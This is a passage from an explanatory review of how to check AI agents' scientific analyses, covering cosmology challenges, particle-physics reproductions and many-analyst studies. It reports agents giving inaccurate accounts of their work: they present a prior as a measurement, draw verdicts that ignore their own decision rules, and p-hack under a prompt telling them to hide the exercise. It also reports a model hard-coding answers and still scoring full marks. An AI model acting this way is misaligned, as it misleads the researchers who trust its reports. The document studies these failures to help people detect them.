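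This test can catch a bias that coverage misses. Suppose a method's estimates are too high by half their scatter, but its error bars are 13% wider than that scatter. The error bars still contain the true value 68% of the time, but the true value falls below them in 26% of cases and above them in only 5%. An unbiased method would have about 16% on each side. A plot of the counts would make the imbalance obvious.

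Entrants in the weak-lensing challenge submitted only an estimate and an error bar for each parameter, so nobody could run the full procedure on their submissions. A close substitute is to calculate the percentile of each true value within the bell curve defined by the estimate and error bar. Those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior will pass simulation-based calibration, because the true values and the samples then come from the same distribution. The test is therefore useful only alongside a score that rewards precision. It also checks a method only on data generated from the prior and simulator in use. If the prior allowed only the 101 training universes, a method that had memorized them could pass.

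### When every test comes from the same simulator

Dai and colleagues generated both holdouts with the same code and nuisance-parameter distributions as the training maps. The holdouts can therefore reveal overfitting to particular maps or universes, but not an error in the simulator. If the simulator gets the effect of gas outflows wrong, the same error appears in the training and test data, and a method that has learned it still gets a high score.

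Dai and colleagues report that all the winning methods worked very well on new values of the nuisance parameters, but those values came from ranges the methods had trained on. The simulations also hold several properties fixed, including the density of ordinary matter and the expansion rate. They cover one of the survey's six sky regions and one of its four distance bins, and leave out blurring by the telescope and atmosphere. In their April paper, Dai and colleagues expected methods from the challenge to be applicable to real observations, but the holdouts do not test this.

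A search for the highest score on simulations will tend to drop precautions that a method needs for real data, because they lower that score and help only when the simulator is wrong. The Cmbagent team considered blurring the maps to keep the networks from learning from small-scale noise and the effects of gas. Allys and colleagues report in their slides that blurring made the results worse, so the team used unblurred maps. That was the right choice for the challenge, because the training and test maps used the same formula for the gas. Nobody knows the right formula for the real sky, which is why the Dark Energy Survey team discarded much of its small-scale data.

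The Transatlantic Dream Team's work shows how badly a method can do when the simulator changes. The team generated 100,000 extra maps of 10,000 universes with a type of simulation that needs much less computation, matched to the challenge's resolution and galaxy distances. When the team trained only on these maps, its validation score stayed below −20, compared with a best of 11.66 on the challenge's simulations. The team then used another network to correct the extra maps pixel by pixel, and finished training on the challenge's own maps. The challenge's simulations are probably much closer to the real sky than the uncorrected extra maps were to the challenge's simulations, but the leaderboard scores don't measure how close.

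Simulator errors also matter more as methods become more precise. Suppose that a fault in the simulator shifts every estimate of Ωm by the same amount. If the errors are bell-shaped, the coverage of a 68% interval depends on how large that shift is compared with the error bar:

| Shift, in error bars | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 16% |

The Dark Energy Survey team accepted shifts of up to half an error bar from gas outflows. A shift of half an error bar would lower coverage by about six percentage points. If an agent found a method with error bars half as wide, the same shift would reduce coverage to 48%. On maps from the original simulator, the new method would still have exactly the intended coverage and a much better score. Anyone who adopts a more precise method therefore has to check the simulator again, to a stricter standard.

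The most direct check is to run the finished method on maps from a different simulator, preferably one that models gas differently, and divide the average shift in its estimates by the error bar. A check that needs less computing is to add one missing effect at a time to existing maps, such as the alignment of neighbouring galaxies. Researchers should keep the results of both checks out of the agent's score. Once the search has used the second simulator, the method may become fitted to that simulator's faults too, and the researchers will need a third.

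Even two simulators may share a mistake, so it also helps to check whether the real data look like the simulations. Xu and Borrett tested CMBEvolve on this task, which is the second phase of the challenge. Entrants must detect unusual maps without seeing examples of them in advance. The score is the average share of these maps that a method detects when it wrongly flags between 0.1% and 5% of normal ones.

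A method that does well at this could warn cosmologists not to trust an estimate from a real map. But a warning would not show which part of the simulator is wrong or how far the error has shifted the estimate. The most dangerous faults may also cause no warning. If a fault changes the maps in the same way as a slightly higher Ωm would, a real map will look normal and the estimate will be wrong.

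## Finding errors when the true answer is unknown

A search can rank its methods by score and test the winner on held-out data. An agent that runs one analysis of one real dataset has neither safeguard. If its code crashes, the researcher knows something is wrong. A silent error, which is a wrong result with no crash, warning or caveat, is more dangerous, and researchers have to find it from indirect signs.

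### Whole analyses in particle physics

Particle physicists have published many careful measurements along with the data behind them, so an agent can repeat the work and compare its answer. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026) describes a framework for doing this called Just Furnish Context (JFC), released in March and revised in June. In the June version, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 made five measurements with archived data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former electron–positron collider, and one with data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Four earlier analyses used Claude Opus 4.6 and data from DELPHI, another detector at the older collider, but the paper does not give their numerical results.

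Each analysis began with a short prompt that named the measurement and the data. The agents chose which collisions to keep, how to estimate the background, which uncertainties to include and which statistical model to fit. For the ALEPH measurements, they could also search published papers from the older collider. A typical run took about ten hours.

People supplied more than the prompt. JFC's instructions set out the usual stages of an analysis, list the standard sources of uncertainty and specify the software. Another physicist had preprocessed the ALEPH data, and some prompts named part of the method. Other agents reviewed each stage. The main analysis used simulated data first and then a random 10% of the real data. A person had to approve the fit to all the real data.

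Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the results with published values. These are five of them:

| Quantity | Agents | Published | Agents' error bar ÷ published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.189 ± 0.003 | 13 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.495 ± 0.004 | 2.9 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 21 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.001 | 22 |
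| Higgs signal, relative to theory | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 2.8 |

Eight of the nine results were within two standard errors of the published value. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the agents' error bars were 3 to 22 times as wide as the published ones. The strong-force estimate could have been a third too low and still fallen within two standard errors. Some of the extra width arises because the public data lack calibrations that the original teams had, and because the published neutrino and strong-force values combine many measurements.

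The exception was the width of the Z boson, which came out 3.4 standard errors too low. The agents' error bar was within a factor of three of the published one for only two quantities, including this one, so the mismatch came in one of the two strictest comparisons. In their report, the agents attribute the shift to an imperfect correction for collisions recorded away from the peak energy. Without a published width, that remark would have been a reader's main clue that the error bar was too small.

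One of the agents' measurements, of the Lund jet plane, has no published counterpart. The plane maps the angles and momenta at which quarks radiate, and apparently nobody had measured it in electron–positron collisions. The first draft wrongly claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulations. Agent reviewers traced the error to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties. Moreno and colleagues offer the final map as a candidate result for others to check. They also found that the agents often diagnosed a problem correctly in their reports but didn't fix it, so a report's limitations section is a good place to start reading.

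Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, gave people more control. In their case study, ChatGPT and Codex (model versions not stated) helped reproduce a published study of simulated Higgs boson decays at a planned collider. The study's main result is I₃, a number used to test whether two particles are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. People defined the task, supplied the conventions, authorised the large simulation runs and interpreted the results. The agents worked out the steps from the published study, wrote and connected the code, traced software faults and proposed checks.

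The four resulting values of I₃ were all within 2% of the published ones, but they come from overlapping selections of the same simulated events, so they are far from independent confirmations. The agents also had the paper, though they were told not to use its results as targets. Gao and colleagues fixed the analysis before the formal comparison, but nothing technical prevented the agents from seeing the published numbers earlier.

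### How often code runs but gives the wrong answer

Short tasks with known answers let researchers count silent errors. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested Cmbagent, the system used in the lensing challenge, on 14 calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts the properties of the light left over from the early universe. They ran each task ten times in each of three setups, for a total of 420 trials: Cmbagent with CAMB's documentation, Cmbagent alone, and a bare language model that had one attempt to write the code.

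A trial scored 0 if it produced no usable file. Otherwise, its score was the accuracy of the input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the output curve.

| System | Trials with a usable file | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Cmbagent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |
| Cmbagent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| Bare language model | 9% | about 0 |

The bare model nearly always failed visibly. Cmbagent without documentation was more dangerous because in about 47% of its trials, the parameters were roughly right but the output was wrong. These made up about three-quarters of the trials that produced a usable file, so running without a crash was poor evidence of a correct answer.

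Even with documentation, the agent failed almost completely on two of the fourteen tasks, scoring 0.09 and 0.02. The average was still 0.85 because the other twelve averaged about 0.98. Both mistakes were in steps that the documentation didn't explain. For example, one task asked for a curve, and the agent calculated the right values but then replaced them with their average.

These scores are a poor guide to current agents. The bare model was GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. Rawat and Flek write in their conclusion that all three systems used GPT-4o-mini, but they write in their methods section that Cmbagent ran with its default models.

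They also ran Cmbagent five times on each of four research problems, which covered supernova distances, the dark matter in a galaxy, the sizes of planets, and galaxies that act as gravitational lenses. Some of the answers were badly wrong, but the agent never warned that a result was unreliable.

### Newer models on longer tasks

Newer models can do much longer tasks, but silent errors still reach their final results. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a seven-stage analysis. It starts with videos of flies whose neurons were activated with light and ends with a statistical test of whether the activation changes how long each foot stays on the ground. When given single stages, the agents passed two of the seven almost every time, and Opus 4.6 always passed the final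 stage. When they had to run the whole pipeline, the agents failed the final stage in all 12 trials and detected only one of 48 significant effects.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reanalyse the records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration. The agent wrote its own analysis plan in nine runs, received one from the investigators in another nine, and only proposed research questions in a further nine. Median times to gaining or losing vision matched the published study almost exactly, but the regression models often went wrong. A clinician judged only eight of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory.

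In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) built 20 medical databases with known answers. Each has 54,000 simulated participants and hidden rules for which proteins cause heart disease. Nine models ran 540 analyses in total. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 40 and 35 points out of 100, and each found 64% of the true causes on average. But no model averaged more than 2.9 of the 15 points available for rejecting misleading proteins and explaining why they mislead.

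When an agent works on real data, researchers usually judge it against a published analysis, which may itself be wrong. Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in scientists' own code that had survived peer review. Wu and colleagues found that the published eye study violated an assumption of its regression model, and the agents repeated this mistake without testing the assumption. When the team later asked for such tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so it makes sense to list them in the instructions.

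### Wrong units

Unit errors are among the easiest to find because they usually change a result by a recognisable factor. In one CAMB task, most trials left out a setting, which made the output wrong by a factor of about 100,000. By default, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is the multipole. At ℓ = 800, that factor is about 102,000. Comparing a single point with a published graph would reveal the mistake.

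Correct numbers can also mislead if they are reported in an unusual unit. In several runs of the eye study, Sonnet 4.6 reported that each extra letter a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 7.5%. The published figure is 43% for every five letters. The two figures agree, because 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, but a doctor expecting the usual five-letter figure would think starting vision mattered far less than it does.

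One of Rawat and Flek's planet analyses gave the logarithm of a mass as 4.94, which they could not compare directly with the published value of 127 ± 17 Earth masses. The mass is 140 Earth masses if the logarithm is natural, which agrees with the published value, but 87,000 Earth masses, or about 270 Jupiters, if it is base-10. Requiring units in every column name and output label would remove the ambiguity.

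Unit errors can also involve time. In four cases, the fly agents stopped training a network because they thought it had run 13 to 42 times longer than it had. They had mistaken total processor time, which adds up the time used by all the cores, for elapsed time.

A unit error that affects only part of a dataset is harder to notice. In five of the simulated medical databases, one clinic reports a protein level P as 2.2P + 1.1. If the protein has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere, that clinic's values will have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 2.2. A table of means and standard deviations by clinic would make the error obvious, but a single average for the whole database might not.

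### Parameters the data cannot determine

Some errors come from asking the data for something they don't contain. Rawat and Flek gave Cmbagent a catalogue of supernovae and asked for two numbers: the share of dark energy in the universe, ΩΛ, and the Hubble constant, H₀, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. These supernovae all have nearly the same true brightness, M, so their apparent brightness, m, indicates their distance:

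m = M + 5 log₁₀(distance / 10 parsecs)

In the standard model of cosmology, distance equals 1/H₀ multiplied by a function f of the redshift z and ΩΛ, and by a constant. Therefore

m = (M − 5 log₁₀ H₀) + 5 log₁₀ f(z, ΩΛ) + constant

The data determine the value in brackets but can't separate its two parts. Raising H₀ from 70 to 77 puts every supernova 9% closer, but making them all intrinsically 0.21 magnitudes fainter cancels this exactly, so both versions fit equally well. Only other evidence, such as independent distances to some nearby supernovae, can fix M and therefore H₀.

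If M is unknown, the likelihood is the same for every value of H₀, so the posterior is the same as the prior. The prior here gave equal probability to all values from 50 to 90, so its mean is 70 and its standard deviation is 40/√12, or 11.5. A result of 70 ± 12 would look like a rough but sensible measurement, because the best modern measurements lie between about 67 and 73.

In all four completed runs, the agent reported this prior as a measurement. Rawat and Flek say the agent departed from the task by including H₀, but they explicitly ask for H₀ in the prompt they print. The agent's mistake was not warning that the supernova data couldn't determine it. The runs still scored 0.97 for accuracy because the score covered only ΩΛ, which these data do determine. The agent's average ΩΛ was 0.722, and the published value is 0.720.

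Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the widths of the posterior and the prior. If the widths are nearly equal, the data have added almost nothing. Researchers can also shift the prior and repeat the fit. With a prior range of 60 to 120, the "measurement" of H₀ would become 90 ± 17. Widening the range equally on both sides is a weaker test, because a range of 30 to 110 still gives a mean of 70.

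Changing the prior does not reveal every result that comes from an assumption instead of the data. The catalogue's makers had to choose a value for M to calculate the distances it lists. A fit that treats those distances as direct measurements will return a narrow range for H₀ that depends entirely on that choice. Someone can discover this only by reading how the makers calculated the distances.

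Six of the simulated medical databases contain a similar problem. In each, one genetic variant affects both a protein that causes disease and one that does not, so genetic evidence can't show which protein is the cause. An agent can report this ambiguity, or use its budget to run a simulated experiment that reduces one protein and measures the effect. When they had the budget, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tested the true cause in 14 of 24 cases.

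Fifteen databases contain a different kind of pair, in which the true cause acts mainly over several years. No agent ran an experiment on either member of such a pair. The agents knew how to run the decisive test but didn't recognise that they needed it. This helps explain why the largest experimental budget raised Opus 5's average score by only 0.13 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.07.

### Results at the edge of the allowed range

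A prior with limits can distort a result even when the data are informative. In one planet analysis, the agent's estimate of how much planets of the same mass vary in size stopped at 0.5, the largest value the prior allowed. In one fit to the galaxy, the concentration of the dark matter (how strongly it gathers towards the centre) also stopped at its upper limit of about 30. The agent did not mention either problem.

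Such a limit also affects other parameters. If the model can't allow enough natural variation among planets, it treats ordinary differences between them as strong evidence about the relation between mass and size, so the error bars on that relation will usually be too narrow.

Software can flag any posterior with a large share of its probability near a limit. The next step is to widen the range and refit. If the estimate settles inside the new range, the old range was too narrow. If it moves to the new limit, either the data don't constrain the parameter or the model is wrong. Physical limits, such as zero for a mass, should stay.

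### Disagreement between runs

Rawat and Flek had Cmbagent estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 five times from how fast the galaxy's stars and gas orbit. Each run had the same data and instructions, so the answers should have been very close. They ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹²·⁹ times the mass of the Sun, a factor of about 800. The published value is about 10¹², and none of the five came within five standard errors of it.

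Part of this spread has a physical explanation, because orbits depend mainly on the mass inside them. With the published concentration of 6.8, a dark matter total of 10¹² solar masses puts about 160 billion solar masses within 30 kiloparsecs (about 100,000 light years) of the centre. A total seven times as large, with a concentration of 2.1, puts the same amount there, and the highest estimates did come with very low concentrations. But a total of 10¹⁰ solar masses is only 10 billion, which is too little at any concentration, so the lowest estimate probably came from a mistake in the fit. Plotting the fitted speeds over the measured ones should make that mistake obvious.

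Repeating an analysis with more data can also reveal that an estimate from a small sample was too large. In Gao and colleagues' study, one step discarded muons that had too much other energy nearby. In an early test with 1,000 simulated events, this step seemed to change I₃ by 0.66. With the final definitions, the same events gave 0.24 ± 0.27, and 200,000 events gave 0.043 ± 0.019. In the most selective sample, the small test gave 1.46 ± 0.57, which would ordinarily count as statistically significant but was 13 times the final value.

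Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. When Sonnet 4.6 planned the eye analysis itself, seven of the nine runs included 5,794 eyes in one calculation instead of the correct 5,978, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong number. Wu and colleagues traced this to code that excluded patients exactly at an eligibility limit. Runs of the same model share its tendencies, so they aren't independent checks. In separate sessions without the data, the model recalled the published figure of 5,978.

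The investigators' plan largely fixed this error, but another appeared. The plan excluded the number of injections from the regression, yet all eight completed runs included it. Four runs still estimated the effect of starting vision at about 1.43, close to the published value, while the other four estimated it at 1.22 to 1.26. Without a published answer, investigators could have told from this even split that something was wrong, but not which runs to believe. Comparing the regression formula with the plan would have revealed the error in all eight.

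To find the source of a disagreement, a researcher can compare the runs step by step, starting with the numbers of patients, rows and events and ending with the formula. The source may be a bug or a choice on which competent analysts differ. Moreno and colleagues repeated their Higgs measurement once with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's best estimate was below zero, while the estimates from the other two models were near or above the predicted value of 1. The error bars are so wide that all three results are compatible, and one run per model is too few to say much about the models.

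### Implausible results

In one run of the eye study, Sonnet 4.6 reported that patients who started with better vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. The agent noticed the oddity but explained it instead of checking its code. The code had split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. This error also raised the statistical model's concordance, the share of patient pairs it ranks correctly, from 0.749 to 0.867. A researcher could easily mistake that increase for a real improvement. Splitting follow-up into more rows should not change the total follow-up time or the number of events, so software can check both.

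Results that are too good also deserve suspicion. An early version of JFC's Higgs analysis included a test of how well the model fitted the data, and every fit got a p-value of about 0.99. Even a correct model should get a p-value that high only about once in a hundred fits. The agent eventually found that it had written the test incorrectly, and the standard test gave a p-value of 0.065.

Exact values can also be a sign of an error. In the simulated Higgs study, the agents were checking whether muons close to a jet (a spray of particles) were more likely to be discarded. The distance to the nearest jet was exactly zero for 37.5% of the muons, because the software had counted the muons themselves as part of the jets. The agents recognised the problem and measured the distance to the original quarks instead.

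Agents are less reliable at judging pictures. Horstmann and colleagues found that the fly agents misread an image, dismissed a real problem or looked at an uninformative image more often than they found and fixed a fault when checking images of their intermediate results. One submitted tracking program placed its marker visibly off target on every fly it correctly detected. The agents had no score for tracking, and in six of the eight tracking trials with several versions, the agent did not submit its best one. In four, it submitted something worse than its first attempt. The agents did have a score for locating parts of the fly's body, and they submitted their best version in nine of 11 such trials. A person should therefore look at the plots whenever the agent has no score.

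An analysis can miss an effect and still give a plausible result. The full fly pipeline found almost no differences between the groups of flies, which could have been a genuine finding. To locate the fault, the researchers gave the agents' programs the correct output from earlier stages. Correct tracking alone made little difference, but with every earlier stage correct, three of the six trials passed. Nobody has those correct outputs for real data, but researchers can add an effect of known size to the data and check that the pipeline finds it, as JFC requires for particle signals.

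A correct answer also doesn't show that the analysis was sound. In one of the simulated medical databases, GPT-OSS-20B identified exactly the right proteins by simply looking for correlations. It also hard-coded whether a drug should raise or lower each protein instead of calculating it. It still got full marks for those directions because Margolis and colleagues score only the final claims.

Judging results by whether they look plausible also introduces a bias, because unexpected answers get more scrutiny than expected ones. JFC's first Higgs fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20, where theory predicts 1. The agent then found that it had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to a background from top quarks, although it had already measured that background in separate data. Using the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The correction was reasonable, but the agent made it after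 seeing the answer, and might not have looked for the problem if the first fit had given 1. Both results agree with the published value of 1.01 ± 0.41, so that value can't be used to tell which fit is better. Checking, before anyone saw the result, that the fit used every background measurement would have avoided this doubt.

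## Measuring how far the conclusion depends on the agent's choices

Two analyses can disagree even when neither contains an error. For example, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, asked 150 Claude agents how trading in a large American stock fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by the price, and the price rose. Someone who read only one report would not know that the answer depended on this choice.

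An agent makes dozens of choices in a typical analysis, such as which sample, variables, model and test to use. Statisticians call one complete set of these choices a specification. A researcher who runs an agent once usually sees the result of only one specification, but needs results from many to find out how much the choices affect the conclusion.

### When human teams analyse the same data

In a many-analyst study, many researchers separately test the same hypothesis on the same data. In a well-known example published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

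In a larger 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau's group catalogued the teams' decisions in detail, but 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

Some of the disagreement was related to the researchers' politics. In a 2026 reanalysis, George Borjas and Breznau found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while teams in favour tended to report the opposite. These views were not randomly assigned, so the teams may also have differed in training or preferred methods.

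Researchers can assign beliefs to agents, and can afford to run many more analyses with them than with human analysts. Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558, while a human study of similar questions, with 164 finance teams, took about 27 person-years.

### When agents analyse the same data

The same language model can produce different results from identical instructions. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write code to analyse government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The study included 480 attempts, with ten for most combinations of model, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words). Attempts with the same combination sometimes gave different estimates, even at a temperature of zero.

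The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mainly to how the code prepared the data. Some programs dropped appointments with no department name. Programs also sorted the records differently, which changed who counted as a first-time appointee. Most attempts found no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate, but a few found one. The models wrote their code without seeing its output, so the amount of variation may differ for agents that can inspect and revise their work.

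In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, first released in February, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested full agents on three datasets: Silberzahn's red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys that record how much television news people watch. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Bertran and colleagues specified the exact quantity to estimate, which rules out disagreements like the one between dollars and shares, and let the agents choose everything else.

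Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 audited the full record of each run. It rejected runs that had invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or lacked a proper measure of uncertainty, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. Results still varied widely among the analyses that passed. In the election data, the estimated effect of watching television news ranged from negative to positive.

"Passed" here means that one language model, Sonnet 4.5, audited the run and found no serious fault. When the prompt didn't ask agents to search for supporting evidence, the auditor rejected 3% to 8% of the runs by Sonnet 4.5 agents and 13% to 31% of the runs by agents using other models. The Sonnet agents may have done better work, or the auditor may have been biased towards analyses similar to its own.

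Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect on how often agents said the data supported it, but telling them to search for favourable specifications had a much larger effect. The strongest version added "I DONT CARE HOW" and told agents not to mention the exercise in their reports. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between this prompt and the sceptical one by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

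### Can a stated belief change the result?

A researcher is more likely to mention a belief in passing than to demand a particular answer. Two experiments in mid-2026 tested the effect of such passing mentions, partly with the same immigration surveys, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou reported that the beliefs they gave agents affected the agents' results. Each agent received a paragraph stating a belief, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 runs for each belief.

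On all four questions (immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria), the agents' findings tended to support the belief they had been assigned. On immigration, the pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents'. This means that for a rise of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the population, the pro-immigration agents' estimate of the change in support for welfare was two percentage points higher. The gap between human teams was 0.028.

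Reviewers judged most of these analyses sound. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of 160, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers read summaries of each specification instead of the code, so they could judge the choices but would have missed most computing errors. The human experts agreed only moderately.

Miao and colleagues then repeated the immigration experiment on null data, which they made by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years so that there was no effect to find. The two groups still differed by 0.008, so beliefs can produce a gap through the choice of analysis alone.

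The logs show that agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose a main finding. For example, two agents found small negative effects of immigration in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to control for them. Either response is reasonable, but if an agent questions only unwelcome results, its conclusions will drift towards its belief.

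A month earlier, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) had found almost no such effect. The study tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, running each 20 times with an anti-immigration belief in the prompt and 20 times without. The belief changed some methods. For instance, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex added more controls for stable differences between countries. But both agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

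### Why the two experiments disagree

The designs differ in several ways that would make a belief matter more in Miao and colleagues' experiment:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, then GPT-5.4 as a check | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | Pro- against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each planned after seeing earlier results | Full plan written before any analysis |
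| Mention of the belief | Reminder in every round | Once, at the start |
| Earlier research | Each belief came with a claim that existing evidence supported it | Agents knew that a previous study had found no general effect |
| Outcome | One chosen estimate per run | Average of all estimates in a run, and a verdict |

The order of work is probably the most important difference between the two experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any results, and were told not to tune the results. This resembles the first round of the other experiment, in which beliefs also made almost no difference.

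The outcome measure also matters, because an average over every estimate in a run can't show whether an agent favours a welcome result when it has to pick one. But this explains only part of the disagreement. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, even the average of each round's ten estimates moved towards the belief over successive rounds.

Comparing two opposite beliefs would also produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. The newer models may also be harder to influence. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-5.4, so the effect is not limited to Claude. They did not test Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A gap remained when they fixed the quantity to be estimated, so fixing it does not explain the difference.

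Alizadeh and colleagues' evidence on verdicts is also weaker than the evidence on averages. When the prompt included the belief, five of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that immigration reduces support, up from two. With so few runs, the true change could be anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points.

A better test would use one current model and separately vary whether the agent has to plan before seeing results and whether it has to choose a single finding. Until someone runs that test, the safest course is to leave beliefs out of the prompt and have the agent commit to its main specification before it sees any estimates.

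### Verdicts can change when estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the number of runs in which Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis rose from two of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five.

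One explanation in the paper is that Claude Code wrote explicit decision rules into fewer of its plans, such as declaring support only if at least four of six results are negative and significant. With the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans had such a rule, and with the new prompt only eight did.

However, missing rules can't account for most of the change. Twelve plans had no rule, so even if the agents declared support in all twelve of those runs, they must also have done so in at least six of the eight runs with a rule. Part of the reason may be that the agents ignored their rules. They quoted a rule from the plan in only two conclusions, down from ten.

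A written rule is therefore not enough if the agent also decides whether to follow it. A short script can apply the rule to the table of estimates and print the verdict, which the agent can then explain. Readers should still compare the verdict with the table, because an average of the estimates would have shown almost nothing wrong with these runs. Human researchers' conclusions can also fail to match their results. In Breznau's study, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' verdicts.

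### Listing the choices and screening them

To find out how much a conclusion depends on such choices, researchers need a record of the alternatives. The simplest approach is to run many agents and save every specification they try, including those they discard. Researchers should also save the code, not just the written report. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 results from a published immigration study, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of them exactly without the original code and all of them with it. The published study left out details such as how to treat a number that meant "no answer" in the income data.

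Running many agents is wasteful, though, because most of them rediscover the same options. Gao and Xiao therefore developed a second approach, agentic multiverse analysis, which starts from a published paper, its data and its code:

1. One agent reproduces the published result.
2. A second lists the possible choices, typically well over a hundred options.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to test for significance.
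4. A fourth writes a script that runs a selection of the surviving combinations, usually 100 to 250.
5. A fifth checks the script, and nobody uses the results until it has no serious faults.

The third agent rates the options before the alternative estimates exist, so it can't reject an option because of the resulting estimate. The published result already exists by then, so it is best to hide it from the agent too.

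Even a careful screening process involves debatable choices. One of the papers studied a policy that began on a single date, and Gao and Xiao tested the paper's result against a set of false start dates. With the first set, the overall pattern was not significant (p = 0.09 on one measure and 0.12 on another). The code reviewer objected that the real date affected most of those comparisons. After the agents moved the false dates further away, the first p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.035. The reason for the change was sound, but readers need to know about both versions.

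### How often published results survive

Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. For every paper, they report how many of the valid specifications agree with the published direction, and how many are also statistically significant. These are five of the papers:

| Paper | Same direction | Same direction and significant | A choice that mattered |
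|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How to define the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to calculate the standard errors |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether to compare with places that already had the policy |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | How the model represents the treatment |
| J | 93% | 47% | Whether to compare each unit only with itself |

The last percentage needs careful reading, because a result can lose significance in two different ways. In Paper E, most valid specifications point in the opposite direction, which casts doubt on the finding itself. In Paper C, the typical estimate is about 20% larger than the published one but much less certain. The policy applied to whole areas, while the paper treated smaller units within each area as separate evidence. Calculating standard errors by area raises the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150. The effect may well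 be real, but the data provide much weaker evidence for it than the paper suggested.

A result can also lose significance just because a specification uses less data, which widens the error bars, so it helps to report the size of the estimates and their error bars beside the survival rate.

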